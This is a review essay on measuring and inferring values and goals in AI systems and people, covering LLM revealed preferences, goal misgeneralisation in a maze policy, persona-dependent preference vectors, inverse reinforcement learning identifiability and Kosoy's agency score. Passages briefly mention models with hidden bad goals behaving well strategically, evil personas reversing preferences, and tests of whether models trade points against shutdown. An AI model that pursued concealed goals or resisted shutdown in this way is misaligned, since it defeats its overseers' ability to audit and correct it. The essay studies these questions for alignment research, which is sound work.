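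The models could do better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Prizes that would fund something generally harmful made the work worse, and it won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. So a value-laden prompt could affect quality, but the models' own rankings of less extreme outcomes did not. Our smoker would be similar if she said she would rather give up smoking than win a holiday, but tried no harder for one than for the other. A disposition might still guide choices without affecting effort, as the aversion to tedium suggests.

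Economic games show a related gap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the final round of each game, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself earned.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred models' preferences from their decisions. They gave four models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient was ill. Separately, they had the models diagnose illness, diagnose no illness, or defer. They then found the relative penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals that best explained the decisions. Leaving deferral aside, if the penalty for a missed illness is four times the penalty for a false alarm,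 it makes sense to diagnose illness whenever its probability exceeds 20%. They also asked the models to state their own penalties, and compared how many decisions the stated and inferred penalties explained.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
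| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. In some of the medical tasks, the models also deferred almost every time, which makes their decisions easy to predict. Even so, the stated costs predicted the decisions badly, which suggests that just asking a model may not reveal what it would endorse on reflection. Adding the true probability to the prompt made decisions more consistent, but the last column shows that it also changed the costs that best explained them, as if the cost of deferring had risen. This is a problem because a fact about a patient should change a decision-maker's beliefs but not her preferences.

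### Finding a goal inside a network and editing it

Behaviour alone can also mislead us about an agent's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have a goal but keep failing at the task because it lacks the skill, and that a system with bad goals may behave well as long as doing so serves those goals. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with measurements of internal representations.

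Three years earlier, a team that included Turner had examined the internals of a simpler system, a maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). During training, the cheese that the network was meant to reach had always been near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues something other than what its designers intended.

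The network's choice between cheese and corner was partly predictable. Using three distances in each of about 5,000 mazes, Mini and colleagues predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to get there, so seeing the cheese nearby seemed to trigger pursuit of it, roughly as shard theory would predict.

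About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels, which are grids of activations, tracked the location of the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced the activations in them with ones recorded in other mazes. This changed the most probable move at the decision point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They then raised a single activation out of 32,768, and the network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't work everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

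Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, and the channels do affect what the network pursues. But we would also expect this result if the edit changed only where the network represented the cheese as being, like convincing the smoker that there are cigarettes in the kitchen. To show that they had edited the goal itself, they would need to make the network stop pursuing cheese while it still correctly represented where the cheese was.

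Later work edited other steps between wanting and acting. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. Changing the agent's internal representation of what it was about to do made it form and carry out worse plans. This shows how to change the agent's plan but doesn't explain why the agent wanted to solve the puzzle.

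Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to desire in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two open language models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, and fitted a utility to each task based on the choices. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict the utilities. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space, which they call the preference vector. Adding this vector to the first task's activations and subtracting it from the second's raised the probability that Gemma would choose the first task to about 99%, and doing the reverse lowered it to about 1%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

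The vector may represent more than preference, since it also distinguishes true statements from false ones. Its scores depend on the character the model is playing. Gemma's vector scored harmless tasks above harmful ones when the model played the default assistant, but the order reversed when a prompt gave it an evil persona. A probe trained on the assistant predicted some of the evil persona's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24, although the two personas' preferences correlated at −0.15. The personas therefore seem to share part of the mechanism that produces preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a common set of preferences underlying the personas. If there is none, the lasting feature of the model is the mechanism, and a short prompt can change which preferences it produces.

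### What a usable definition must do

To support Baker's comparison, a definition has to identify something we can measure in both brains and networks. We can observe choices and the effects of context in both. Reward signals and value functions are harder, because researchers dispute whether brains compute value at all. Internal goals could in principle be measured in both, but nobody can edit a person's brain as precisely as Gilg and colleagues edited Gemma. Reflective endorsement suits people best, but even in people we have only a rough idea of how to measure it.

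The definition must also predict behaviour in situations that weren't used in the measurement. The rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's study predicted new choices of the same kind very well, but not how well the models would write. Mini and colleagues' distances predicted behaviour in held-out mazes, but these were of the same kind, and a harder test would use a different type of task. The smoker's month in another city would be a test of this sort if we wrote down our prediction before she left.

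Finally, a definition must allow us to find that a system has no values of the kind we are looking for. A forced choice makes a system pick something even if it has no preference, so we can easily mistake a tie-breaker for a value. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) designed a test that could give a negative result. They told eight models to maximise their points in a simple game, but attached a penalty to the highest-scoring move, such as shutdown or a loss of computing power, at intensities from 0 to 10. In another version, a lower-scoring move earned the model free time. A model that cared about these things should give up points more readily as the stakes rise. Of the 48 combinations of model and type of penalty or reward, 54.2% showed no detectable trade-off and only 10.4% showed what Mikaelson and colleagues count as meaningful coherence.

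This negative result is limited because the prompt set maximising points as the goal, so a model that ignored the threat of shutdown may simply have been following instructions. A test of values therefore needs two checks. It should detect a disposition that experimenters have deliberately trained into a network, and it should find nothing in a network with random parameters.

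## Why behaviour alone does not determine values

Economists use a person's choices to infer how she ranks outcomes. Machine-learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to do much the same with behaviour that unfolds over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a lot of a given reward, while the inverse method tries to infer the reward from a policy or from recordings of an agent following it.

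Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally and asked which rewards would make its policy optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward that would make it good at a task. The second use doesn't require the observed agent's real reward. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng considered rewards that are weighted sums of measurable features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb. They showed that a program can imitate an expert by matching how often the expert encounters each feature, although this doesn't determine the weights. But comparing a person's values with a model's does require the real weights.

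### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell found that far too many rewards fit any given behaviour. The extreme case is a constant reward. If an agent that never stops acting receives c at every step, whatever it does, its return is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

If the reward is a constant c = 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, every policy earns a total discounted reward of 10. Every policy is therefore optimal, and a constant reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the constant reward, but the agent's real reward may not have a wide margin.

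Other rewards that fit are harder to spot. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. To see its effect, add up the new rewards over a lifetime that starts in state s₀. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁). The second step contributes −Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later step, and only the first term survives:

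G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Here G and G′ are the returns under the old and new rewards. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's return falls by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

In this example, a cat is always either in the garden or in the kitchen, and can stay or move at each step. It gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the kitchen, and γ is 0.9. Φ is 5 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen.

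| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Garden to garden | 0 | −0.5 |
| Garden to kitchen | 1 | −4 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen to garden | 0 | 4.5 |

Under both the shaped reward and the original, the cat goes to the kitchen and stays there, even though the shaped reward seems to describe a cat that loves going out and hates coming in. From the garden, going in for good is worth −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 under the shaped reward, and staying out for good is worth −0.5/0.1 = −5. The original values were 10 and 0, so the gap is still 10. From the kitchen, staying in is worth 10 and leaving for good is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0, the same as under the original reward.

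Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policy, and that no other change is guaranteed to do so in every environment, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number. Their interest was practical, since engineers often add small rewards to guide a learner, and these can teach behaviour the engineers didn't intend. For example, a bonus for every step towards the cheese, with no penalty for stepping away, could teach the mouse in the grid to walk back and forth.

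*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable after unlimited observation of different kinds of agent. An optimal agent's behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much, so a large set of rewards fits it. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage over the best one (zero or negative) and β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. Our cat loses 1 unit of reward by staying in the garden for one extra step. If β is 1, it goes in 73% of the time. If the kitchen were worth 3 per step, it would go in 95% of the time. We can therefore infer how much reward the cat loses by staying in the garden from how often it stays there.

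Skalse and colleagues proved that two kinds of ambiguity remain for Boltzmann-rational agents. One is potential shaping, and the other arises when an action has random results, because only the average reward affects behaviour. Suppose the cat gets fish half the time and milk half the time when it miaows. A reward of 1 for each produces the same behaviour as 10 for fish and −8 for milk. The same two ambiguities remain under another common assumption, that agents maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

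This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, because all the remaining rewards rank every policy the same way, but it matters once the environment changes. If a new owner always serves milk, one inferred reward is 1 and the other is −8. Skalse and colleagues proved that when enough of the probabilities change, data from the old environment may put essentially no constraint on the inferred reward in the new one. Watching the cat with both owners would reduce the ambiguity, and other researchers have shown that combining data from several environments does so in general.

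### Separating the reward from the planner

All of these results assume that we know how the agent turns its reward into actions. With people, we don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when we have to infer this as well. They call the missing piece the planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy:

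π = p(R)

The planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and limitations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so she has nothing left to learn by watching.

Someone who observes an agent's policy still can't rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that turns it into that policy. One such planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward is. For example, a cat that goes to the kitchen might like the kitchen and choose the actions that bring the most reward. It might instead hate the kitchen and be anti-rational, always choosing the actions that bring the least reward. Or its reward might be zero everywhere, with a planner that sends it to the kitchen regardless.

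The anti-rational cat fits the observed behaviour because minimising −R is the same as maximising R. The same argument applies to a realistic model of a person. If a reward R and a planner with a hundred subtle biases produce her behaviour, then the reward −R produces the same behaviour when paired with a planner that flips the sign of any reward before applying those biases.

These explanations all predict the same behaviour from the cat, but they imply conflicting actions for a helper: leave the kitchen door open, lock the cat out, or do nothing. Experiments such as giving the smoker cigarettes without nicotine would not help either, because her policy already includes what she would do with them. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about helpers that do not know the true reward. Whatever policy such a helper follows, there is some reward for which its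 regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Scientists usually choose among many explanations by preferring simple ones, but that does not solve the problem here, even though the anti-rational cat does seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Any planner and reward that fit will produce the policy with one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Another short instruction turns the policy into a planner that always returns it, whatever the reward. Pairing that planner with a reward of zero adds almost nothing, so this empty explanation is about as simple as any explanation can be.

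Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each extra instruction adds 100 bits. Any planner and reward that together produce the policy then need at least 999,900 bits. The empty explanation needs only about 1,000,100, so it is at most about 200 bits longer than the best alternative. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite.

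The true pair might be just as short, if the shortest way to describe what she does is to describe what she wants and how she plans, but that would still only be a tie. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true pair to be considerably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. They mention an experiment in which people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of such a person would have to specify how far the digits distorted each price, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgments can change when someone argues with her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the true pair's greater length is a conjecture, but the tie between a reward and its opposite doesn't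 depend on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, because one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. They acknowledge this and restrict the result to languages in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. To design a language that favours the true pair, we would already need to know that pair.

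### Small errors about the planner

A roughly correct model of how an agent plans does not guarantee a roughly correct inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that nearly all standard models of behaviour can lead to wrong conclusions if we are mistaken about the agent's discount rate or about how its environment works. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large the resulting error can be. They put the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If we are wrong about the discount rate by any amount, we cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5.

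The cat shows why. Suppose we assume that γ is 0.9 when it is really 0.89. As far as we can tell, the cat's reward might include potential shaping with a Φ of 1,000 for the garden, because at 0.9 the shaping terms cancel. At 0.89 they don't quite cancel, and leave

(0.90 − 0.89) × 1,000 = 10

for every step that ends in the garden, compared with 1 for the kitchen. A helper that adopted this reward and then learned the true discount rate would shut the cat outside.

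Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions lead to outcomes. Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse. If β is 1, a cat that gets a reward of 0.001 for the kitchen and one that gets −0.001 both behave almost at random, so a tiny error in our records could make us infer the opposite preference. Being wrong about β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward.

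These are worst cases, so they show that no guarantee exists, not that every inference will go badly wrong. The cat example also needs an absurdly large Φ, and Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as we don't exclude the true one. Their paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them. We don't yet know whether the result about discount rates also holds for hyperbolic discounting, which seemed to suit the smoker better.

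### Recovering a language model's training objective

Language models are a much easier case than people, because researchers can choose the training reward and check whether they recover it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier. They then fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, so that non-toxic text would score higher than toxic text by a clear margin.

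The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models with these rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of a toxic response fell from 12.38% to 6.15%, slightly below the 6.71% achieved with the original reward. For the larger model, the original reward had lowered the probability only from 23.65% to 22.16%, and the recovered reward lowered it to 22.29%.

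The method appeared to recover the objective more accurately for the larger model than for the smaller one, even though training barely changed the larger model's behaviour. This result is a little suspicious. It probably arose because each round of fitting compared 50 toxic sentences with 50 non-toxic ones, so the researchers had already supplied the distinction they were looking for. Discovering what a model was trained to do would be much harder without that hint.

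Joselowitz and colleagues also found this ambiguity in practice. They saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and compared eight that performed similarly well. Some mainly punished toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits their purpose. That is reasonable for building a filter, but an auditor wants to know which objective the model has.

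Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to measure the ambiguity instead of settling on one reward. They started with a broad probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward and updated it on pairs of responses, one from the trained model and one from the original. The probability that a reward favours the trained model's response o⁺ over the original's response o⁻ was

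P(o⁺ ≻ o⁻) = σ( α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α is a fixed constant. If the distribution stays wide, many different rewards still fit.

The researchers divided the data into five rounds and started each round with the distribution over rewards from the round before. The distribution narrowed every time. When they trained a model with the reward inferred in the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent. Helpfulness was harder to recover than toxicity. The trained model's response scored higher under the inferred reward in 72.5% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion.

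But narrowing is weaker evidence than it appears. Bou and colleagues considered only rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, which they acknowledge is restrictive for complex behaviour. More data will usually narrow the distribution over these rewards even if the true objective is not among them. The formula also assumes that the trained model tends to produce what its objective favours. If the sign of α were reversed, the same data would support the opposite reward equally well.

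*Learning from Failures* (2025) addresses the ambiguity by giving extra weight to difficult pairs, where the inferred reward is uncertain or conflicts with known labels, on the grounds that too many rewards fit the easy pairs. This should help to choose among rewards when the labels are good. But if the labels come from people who already know the right answer, the inference again relies partly on information from outside the model's behaviour.

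Even if we recovered the training reward perfectly, we would not know what these models pursue. A model trained to avoid toxicity could have learned to avoid a list of words instead, just as the mouse may have learned to seek the corner.

### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring values. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For instance, we might assume that an action someone soon regrets was probably a mistake. With a few such assumptions, data might be enough to determine the rest.

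Researchers have tried to reduce the assumptions they need by learning the planner separately, but Shah and colleagues found that this raises serious practical difficulties. People also change as they learn. Someone who has just moved to a city may take a bad route to work every day for a month, and an observer who assumed she was nearly optimal would wrongly infer that she valued something about the route, such as the scenery. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer the reward of an agent that starts out behaving badly and improves. It proves that some inference methods come with guarantees, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. These results still require an assumption about the planner, either that the agent's average regret vanishes over time or that the agent becomes Boltzmann-rational.

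A person's other values are another source of evidence. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about far more than their actions can ever show. He argues that values have a rational structure, in which some generate others, so we can use a model of a person's mind to infer unseen values from known ones. If a woman cares about her grandson and believes that a vaccine will protect him, we can infer that she wants him to have it, even if she never gets to decide. We need her stated beliefs to connect the two values.

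This is probably how people understand each other, and it could let us infer many values from a few well-established ones. It doesn't get around the theorem on its own, because the connections between values survive if we reverse the sign of every value at once. A woman who wanted her grandson to be ill would, by the same reasoning, want him to miss the vaccine. We could ask her what she wants, but her answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker would say the opposite of what she wants. To use her answer, we have to make the normative assumption that people's statements usually reflect their wishes, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

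### Knowing how the agent was built and trained

In *My hopes for alignment*, Baker prefers to break ties between values that fit the same behaviour by using the form in which brains hold values, which is information from outside behaviour. Kosoy also uses more than behaviour, scoring goals on how well they explain an agent's program.

The theorem does not formally cover an observer who can examine a network's parameters, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only the policy. Two networks could always move the mouse in exactly the same way but choose their moves differently. One stores the right move for every state of the grid. The other works out where each move leads and picks the one that brings the mouse closer to the cheese. No behavioural test could distinguish them, but someone who examined their parameters might, and could then reject the explanation that the second network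 has no goal and just follows a fixed list of moves.

Looking inside also makes the anti-rational explanation less troubling. Suppose she finds a network that calculates a number for each move and always picks the move with the lowest number. She could say that it minimises a reward or that it maximises the negative of that reward, but either way it steers the mouse towards the cheese. If we want to know only about value-like dispositions, which are defined by what they steer towards, the two descriptions differ only in wording.

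Moving the cheese is a safe way to find out what the mouse pursues, but we may not be able to test a powerful AI model safely in every situation beforehand. A theory that used the model's training history to predict which solution training reaches could help us infer what the model would pursue in the situations we can't test.

The theorem remains a bigger obstacle when the agent is a person whose values we want an AI to serve. We could not determine whether the smoker's craving or her wish to stop is the mistake, even from a complete account of her brain. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be, and that argument applies to descriptions of brains as much as behaviour. We could therefore use a learning theory to predict what an AI model will pursue and still not know what it should pursue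 on the smoker's behalf.

A theory of learning can also be slightly wrong. Knowing the form in which brains hold values would rule out many candidate rewards, and Skalse and Abate hope that this kind of restriction might make inference more robust. But if the theory got the form wrong, it could rule out a person's actual values, and more data about that person would not correct the mistake.

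## Scoring which goal best explains an agent's program

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer cannot rule out that the cat hates the kitchen and picks the actions that serve its goals worst. She could make progress by asking, for each possible goal, how unlikely it is that random behavior would serve it as well as the cat does. A cat that always goes to the kitchen serves the goal of being there very well and the goal of avoiding it as badly as possible. Several researchers have turned this test into a formula, usually with a penalty for goals contrived to fit the behavior.

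### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a system is worth describing in terms of goals. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it's too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that picks moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its huge list of parameters.

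In their terms, a device is a system we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a system we describe by the function it optimises. If we start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed moves, averaged over all the agents we are considering, and M_d is the same average for devices. Each agent has one goal and makes a best move towards it with probability 1 − ε. We don't know ε, so M_g averages over every value from 0 to 1. Each device reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move.

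Suppose a mouse stands in an L-shaped corridor, facing right. There is cheese at the far end and three other objects lie behind the mouse. It moves right three times, reaches a wall, and moves up three times. If its goal is the cheese, every move was the best one. Averaging over ε gives the first good move a probability of 1/2, and each later one a higher probability because the mouse's record has improved:

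1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 1/7

The cheese is one of four equally likely goals, so it contributes 1/28 to M_g. The objects behind the mouse contribute almost nothing, and M_g comes to 0.0359.

A device makes each of the four moves with probability 1/4 the first time it meets a situation. The probability that it repeats that move is 2/5 the second time and 3/6 the third. The mouse met clear space three times while heading right (1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 = 1/20), a wall once (1/4), and clear space twice while heading up (1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10). Multiplying these gives an M_d of 1/800, or 0.00125, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is 97%. If the cheese had been behind it too, the same six moves would have given 14%. The answer therefore depends on which goals the observer includes.

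Orseau and colleagues ran this comparison on a grid where the possible goals were four coloured balloons. Each number below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the moves, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
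| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent explanation still fit better because the balloon was so hard to reach. The path with a change of direction counts as an agent's only because agents are allowed to switch goals occasionally. If they aren't, the agent figure rises to 92.14 and the device explanation fits better.

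The method gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, but neither explanation fits the path well. Assigning every move a probability of one in four scores 138.6, which is better than both. A test of whether a system has goals should include that baseline. The experimenters also steered the object themselves, so these results show that the method matches our intuitions about a path, but not that it can recover a goal hidden inside a trained system.

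### Kosoy's score for a utility function

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, extends the comparison from four balloons to every utility function that a program could compute. She calls her proposal the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, and gives several versions. One of them scores a utility function U, for an agent with policy π, as

score(U) = log₂(1/p_U) − K(U)

p_U = Pr[ E_π′(U) ≥ E_π(U) ]

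where p_U is the probability that a randomly drawn policy π′ does at least as well on U as the agent does, and K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. A high score means that the agent serves U surprisingly well and that U is not contrived. The highest score over all utility functions measures how agent-like the policy is. Kosoy's full formula also searches over the agent's prior beliefs and counts their complexity along with that of U. The example below keeps the beliefs fixed.

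Suppose the mouse meets 20 junctions and turns left or right at each. It takes the branch with the cheese at every junction except the seventh, and it turns left 12 times. We draw random policies by tossing a coin at each junction, so all 1,048,576 possible policies are equally likely. The description lengths are invented.

| Candidate utility function | K(U) | Policies that do as well | log₂(1/p_U) | Score |
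|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach the cheese | 6 | 21 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| Reach the cheese, but avoid it at junction 7 | 12.3 | 1 | 20 | 7.7 |
| Make exactly these 20 turns | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Turn left | 4 | 263,950 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the cheese | 7 | all but 1 | 0 | −7 |

To compare the candidates, we can turn each score into a weight:

w(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / p_U

An earlier version of Kosoy's plan treats these weights as proportional to the probability that the agent has each utility function. In the example, "reach the cheese" gets 79% of the total weight and the version with an exception gets 21%. All the other utility functions together get about 0.1%.

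Choosing random policies by coin toss works poorly for longer records of behaviour. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits makes 10,000 two-way choices. By copying the program, we could define a utility function that rewards exactly those choices and takes about 1,000 bits to describe. Only one coin-toss policy in 2^10,000 would do as well, so this contrived function would score about 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. Kosoy instead draws policies by their simplicity, so that one with a program of n bits has a probability of roughly 2^(−n) or more. The contrived function then scores about zero. So does the mouse's desire for cheese, because "take the branch with the cheese" is itself a short program. To score highly, a goal must be simple to describe but hard for a simple program to achieve.

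Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces the surprise term with the length of the shortest program that does as well:

g₀(π) = sup_U ( min K(π′) − K(U) )

where the minimum is over policies π′ that do at least as well as π on U, and "sup" means the highest value that the bracket reaches or approaches. If the shortest such program has 1,000 bits and U takes 300, the score is 700. For this version, she can show that some policies score about as high as the length of their own programs, which she has not shown for the version with randomly drawn policies. In both versions, a program can't score much more than its own length, so Kosoy reads the score as roughly the number of bits in the description of a policy that contribute to its agency.

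### From a brain's program to a person's goals

To use this score on a person, an AI would first have to find her in its model of the world. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a list of hypotheses and works best when one of them is true. But an AI can't hold an exact hypothesis about a world that is far larger than itself and contains other minds. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls such an environment non-realizable. Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Kosoy's work, addresses this problem. An infra-Bayesian agent reasons with a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case over the set.

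*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with a bet that pays 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If we know that half the balls are red, the bet is worth 50. If we know only that between 30% and 70% are red, the rule values the bet at 30, its expected payoff in the worst case. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour would pay 50 in both cases, but many people prefer the urn whose contents they know.

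In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy applies such sets to hypotheses about physics and about the outputs of programs. Roughly, a program is running somewhere if the world would look different had its output been different. If 2 + 2 came to 5, a calculator's display would change, so the calculator is running addition. In principle, an AI could use the same test to determine that a brain is running a particular program.

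Kosoy's plan for alignment, which she has renamed Computational Superimitation, combines the two tools. The AI considers which programs the universe is running and uses the agency measure to decide which of them are agents. Some of those will be animals or other AIs, so it must also work out which one is its user. Kosoy suggests starting the AI in a room with the user, who sees everything the AI prints while a camera lets the AI watch her. The user would then be the agent with the shortest causal loop with the AI. The AI then infers a utility function from the user's program as it was before the AI could influence her, so that it has nothing to gain by changing her. It pursues that utility function better than the user could, for example by running computations faster.

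A person's program determines what they would do in every situation, including ones they never meet, so it is much richer evidence than a record of their behaviour. Kosoy speculates that a later version of the measure might treat some of a person's inner life as inputs and outputs, which would make thoughts evidence too. But the plan is still informal, and Kosoy points out a central difficulty. She expects near-perfect inference only as the agency score goes to infinity, and an agent with an infinite score is already optimal and needs no help. For a real person, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out whatever the AI gains by being more capable.

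The physical part of the theory required that an agent never regard the world as worse merely because more computations were running in it. Human preferences conflict with this requirement, since most of us would rather that a life of pure suffering had never existed. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the formalism. She has since said that the problem seems to be solved, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version of the theory without the requirement.

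### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a utility function predicts an agent's actions. For each attainable level of expected utility, it uses the most random policy that achieves exactly that level as a prediction. This assumes nothing about the agent except its expected utility. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is how much more accurately the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does.

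For the mouse that found the cheese at 19 of 20 junctions, the best predictor takes the cheese branch with probability 0.95 at every junction. It gains log₂(0.95/0.5), or 0.926 bits, at each of the 19 and loses log₂(0.5/0.05), or 3.32 bits, at the other one:

MEG = 19 × 0.926 − 3.32 = 14.3 bits

This score is close to the 15.6 bits of surprise in the coin-toss version of Kosoy's score. But a mouse that found the cheese at only one junction would also get 14.3 bits, because the policies MEG uses for prediction include ones that do badly. MEG therefore shows that the location of the cheese explains the mouse's turns, and we have to check separately whether the mouse seeks cheese or avoids it. Kosoy's score distinguishes seeking from avoiding. It would be near zero for a mouse that found only one piece of cheese, since nearly every policy finds at least one.

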